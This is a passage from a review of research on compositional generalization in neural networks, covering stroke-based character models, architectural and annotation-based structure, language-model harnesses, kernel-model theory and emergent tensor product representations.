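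Without its learned preferences about parts, BPL made only about one extra error in 400. The model still divided characters into strokes, but it no longer favoured strokes like those it had seen. Lake and colleagues conclude that recognition may need only a general notion of parts, which the image itself can suggest. BPL also produced convincing new examples after training on only five alphabets, which gave it 350 primitives. Judges trying to tell its examples from human ones were right 52% of the time for one set of alphabets and 57% for the other.

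Familiar parts mattered more when BPL had to invent characters to go with an alphabet. Without them, the judges' success rate rose from 49% to 69%. But this doesn't show that the complete model captured each alphabet's style, because judges were still right only 49% of the time when the researchers paired BPL's inventions with the wrong alphabets. Judges were right 68% of the time when a version of the model redrew the example characters instead of inventing new ones. BPL could therefore do well on the test by producing plausible new characters, whether or not they suited the alphabet. Lake and colleagues cite a separate alphabet-classification experiment in which BPL captured style about as well as people did.

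### Neural networks inside a drawing program

When BPL invents characters, its simple probability tables often produce strokes that overlap in ways real ones don't, because the model chooses each stroke independently of the others, apart from the relation that fixes where it begins. Lake and colleagues had to adjust the probabilities of the invented characters until their stroke overlap and size matched those of real characters.

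Feinman and Lake's 2020 hybrid deals with such dependencies by replacing the tables with neural networks that learn which strokes tend to go together. It still draws a character stroke by stroke, and an ordinary program still turns the strokes into an image. The hybrid made more recognition errors than BPL. Both models had explicit strokes and learned from pen recordings, so comparing them cannot show what explicit strokes contribute.

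Zhou and colleagues' neuro-symbolic model of alien figures divides the work in a similar way. Some of its structure came from its training data, because a purely symbolic model generated many of the practice episodes.

### Structure in the architecture

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, compared networks with roughly equal numbers of weights, trained on the same pictures. Each picture was a grid containing one object, which the network had to move six cells left or up. Shape, colour and direction each had two values, and training covered four of the eight combinations. An answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

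One of their networks could only rearrange whole rows and columns of the picture. It got every new combination right, including the one that differed from all the training combinations in at least two features. On that combination, a standard transformer, a convolutional network and a simple feedforward network produced no correct pictures. A model that divides pictures into objects also failed, even with two extra worked examples per problem.

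The researchers then changed the task from moving the object to rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees turns its rows into columns, which a network that only rearranges rows and columns cannot do in general. None of the networks generalised meaningfully to new combinations.

The built-in structure caused the success on the first task, but the designers had chosen it because they knew what the task required. A network that had learned "move", "rotate" and "blue square" as separate pieces should have handled both tasks. The researchers also handicapped a more flexible network, which chose a source for each pixel separately, by shrinking one of its layers from 256 units to 32 to match the number of weights. That network still got about 80% of the nearer combinations right on the moving task. With many more weights, it improved only slightly on rotation.

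### Annotations on the training data

Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether transformers fail to generalise because they cannot work out the structure of a sentence. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations*, they gave the network that structure and had it decide whether a question and a database query had the same meaning. The test questions combined familiar words and rules in ways that were rare in training.

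The choice of wrong queries affected how hard the test was. Networks did well on new combinations when the wrong query was picked at random from the data, so the researchers instead used nearly correct queries that other networks had produced when trying to translate the question.

A transformer normally lets every word draw on every other word through a process called attention. Kim and colleagues allowed attention only between words connected in the grammatical trees of the question and the query. They also linked each name in the question to the same name in the query. Another version allowed all connections but labelled those that belonged to the trees. The table gives the probability that the network scores a true match above a false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

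| Network | Score on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.874 |
| Extra symbols for the tree, all connections allowed | 0.887 |
| Only tree connections allowed | 0.906 |
| Only tree connections and links between names allowed | 0.966 |
| All connections allowed, tree and name links labelled | 0.882 |
| Restricted connections with labels | 0.972 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because it uses the same type of transformer and the same training procedure as the rows below it. The best version cut that baseline's gap to a perfect score by about three quarters. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the restriction only removes connections, so the ordinary transformer could in principle have learned to ignore the same ones. Merely separating the question from the query did not help, so the details of the tree mattered.

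The networks with restricted connections had extra information, because the trees for the questions came from the grammar that had generated the dataset. The designers had therefore solved the parsing problem before training began. The experiment shows that a transformer can make good use of the correct structure, but not how a learner could find it. The scores are also averages of only two runs.

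### Programs around the network

Designers now often put structure in the harness around a language model. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies the Recursive Language Model, a harness that stores a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code to cut the text into pieces and calls copies of a language model to work on them. This can turn a long task into a series of short, familiar ones, even if the whole task is unlike anything in training.

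The researchers trained the same language model on the same short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks but did worse on the long ones. With the recursive harness, scores on long tasks closely followed those on short ones. Code was often enough for tasks such as tracing paths through a graph, because one short program works at any length. To judge the meaning of many passages, the model also needed to hand them to copies of itself.

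This comparison matches the training but not the tools, because the model without a harness could not run code or store text outside its input. Performance on less similar tasks depended on the model. On eight harder benchmarks, the smaller gains came from practice on short tasks, as the average scores (in per cent) show:

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
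| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive harness, trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |

The harness made the older model worse until it had practised, after which it only matched the model without a harness. The newer model gained 15.6 points from the harness immediately, and practice on short tasks added only 2.4 more.

Zhang and colleagues raised the newer model's average to 58.5% with practice tasks designed for these benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate data from each benchmark, worked out a program that could solve it, and built new tasks that the same program would solve. The training examples came from runs in which the model was given that program as a hint. The extra 12.4 points therefore come partly from advance knowledge of how to divide up each kind of task.

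The researchers also built chains of four tasks, drawn from 87 that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time. The model had to solve each task to receive the next. If its success on each task were independent, it would finish about 90% of the chains, but it finished 55.2%. Telling it to pass the rest of the chain to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%. After it had practised doing so, it finished 77.5%. The researchers did not test people on any of these tasks.

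### What a network can do with parts it already has

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) works out mathematically when a network generalises easily from input that already separates the parts. The theory covers kernel models, which keep their internal features fixed and learn only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. The theory also assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle.

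For an input that it saw in training, such a model adds up a value for each part and a value for the combination:

f(red, circle) = f₁(red) + f₂(circle) + f₁₂(red, circle).

The last term, which is specific to the full combination, lets the model memorise any training set, including exceptions. A new combination has no such term because the model never saw it in training. If "red" and "circle" have each appeared, but never together, the model's answer is f₁(red) + f₂(circle). With three or more parts, the model also adds a value for every smaller combination it saw in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

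Such a model can solve addition, at least in principle. Suppose each symbol stands for a number, and the model is given two symbols and must output the sum of their numbers. If at least one symbol in every training pair stands for 0, the model can learn the value of each symbol and then add two values it has never seen together.

A model whose features encode both individual symbols and pairs of symbols still tends to give answers that are too small when it adds pairs it has not seen. When it learns that the symbols for 3 and 0 make 3, it can attribute that value to the symbol for 3 or to that particular pair. Standard training divides the value in proportion to how strongly the features encode each. If the strengths are 0.4 for the symbol and 0.2 for the pair, the symbol gets two thirds of the value, which is 2. The symbol for 2 similarly gets 1.33, so the model's answer to 3 + 2 is 3.33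 instead of 5. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, and they found that answers shrank in the same way in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers that had to add the values of pictured digits or objects.

The model cannot solve transitive equivalence, in which a learner who knows that A matches B and B matches C should infer that A matches C. Suppose that A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. A positive output means "same group" and a negative one "different groups". If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, additivity requires

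f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

Both outputs on the left should be positive and both on the right negative, so no choice of values can make all four correct. Representing the six items separately doesn't help, because the model needs information about how they are related and can only add up their values.

A model can also fail at a solvable task because of its training data. In one example, a context signal told the learner which of two features determined the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the answer for two thirds of the training items. Networks relied on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the new combinations. The tests with deep networks used tasks that an additive model can solve, so they don't show that deep networks must fail at transitive equivalence.

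### Parts and roles that emerge in training

Networks can also develop separate parts without a designer's help. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for a particular structure in networks that nobody had designed to contain it. In "cats chase dogs", the words are fillers, and each fills a role, such as subject or object. Adding up the vectors (lists of numbers) for the three words would give "dogs chase cats" the same representation. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each filler's vector f by the vector r for its role before adding:

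E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b rescale and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of a trained network. They then replaced those vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. For recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, the answer was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten runs. The formula also worked well for seven large language models. In GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, they could change the role of a single word. After one such edit, the model treated "the spy helped the clever poet" as if "clever" described the spy. Across 31 types of edit, the edits had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average.

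They also fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and found that it usually still worked on lists that contained them. This would be very unlikely if the networks stored each pairing as a separate item. However, the networks themselves had been trained on the missing pairings.

This is puzzling because networks in other studies, including those tested on COGS, have often failed on new pairings. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop structured representations only for pairings that appear in training. They compare this to a table with a separate vector for each word. Training can arrange the vectors so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". But if "queen" never occurs in the training text, training doesn't move its vector to the right place.

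The explanation fits the evidence, but McCoy and colleagues have not tested it, and the failures occurred in networks other than the ones they analysed. A direct test would leave some pairings out of a network's training, then examine both its answers and its internal vectors for those pairings.

### The case for leaving structure out

Designers may not need to build structure into a model if suitable structure emerges in training. McCoy and colleagues' results support this, since neither the small networks nor the language models had explicit roles. Lake and Baroni's meta-learned transformer had no built-in rules, and the Omniglot network AttentiveMatcher had no built-in strokes, yet each matched or beat a model with explicit structure.

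Large pretrained models strengthen the case, because they now outperform typical people on puzzles that their developers did not write rules for. Zhang and colleagues also did not have to tell their model how to divide up the short tasks, because it learned useful divisions by practising with the harness.

Advocates of explicit structure can reply that some of these learners received it through their training data. The meta-learned transformer practised kinds of rule that its designers had chosen, and it later failed on other kinds. McCoy and colleagues also accept that symbolic structure may emerge only when symbolic systems, such as human languages, produce the training data.

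The amount of training data also matters. With only five background alphabets and no rotated characters, AttentiveMatcher did much worse than BPL, although the pen recordings may explain part of that gap. McCoy and colleagues point out that language models receive far more language than children do, and suggest that learning from as little data as people have might require built-in symbolic tendencies.
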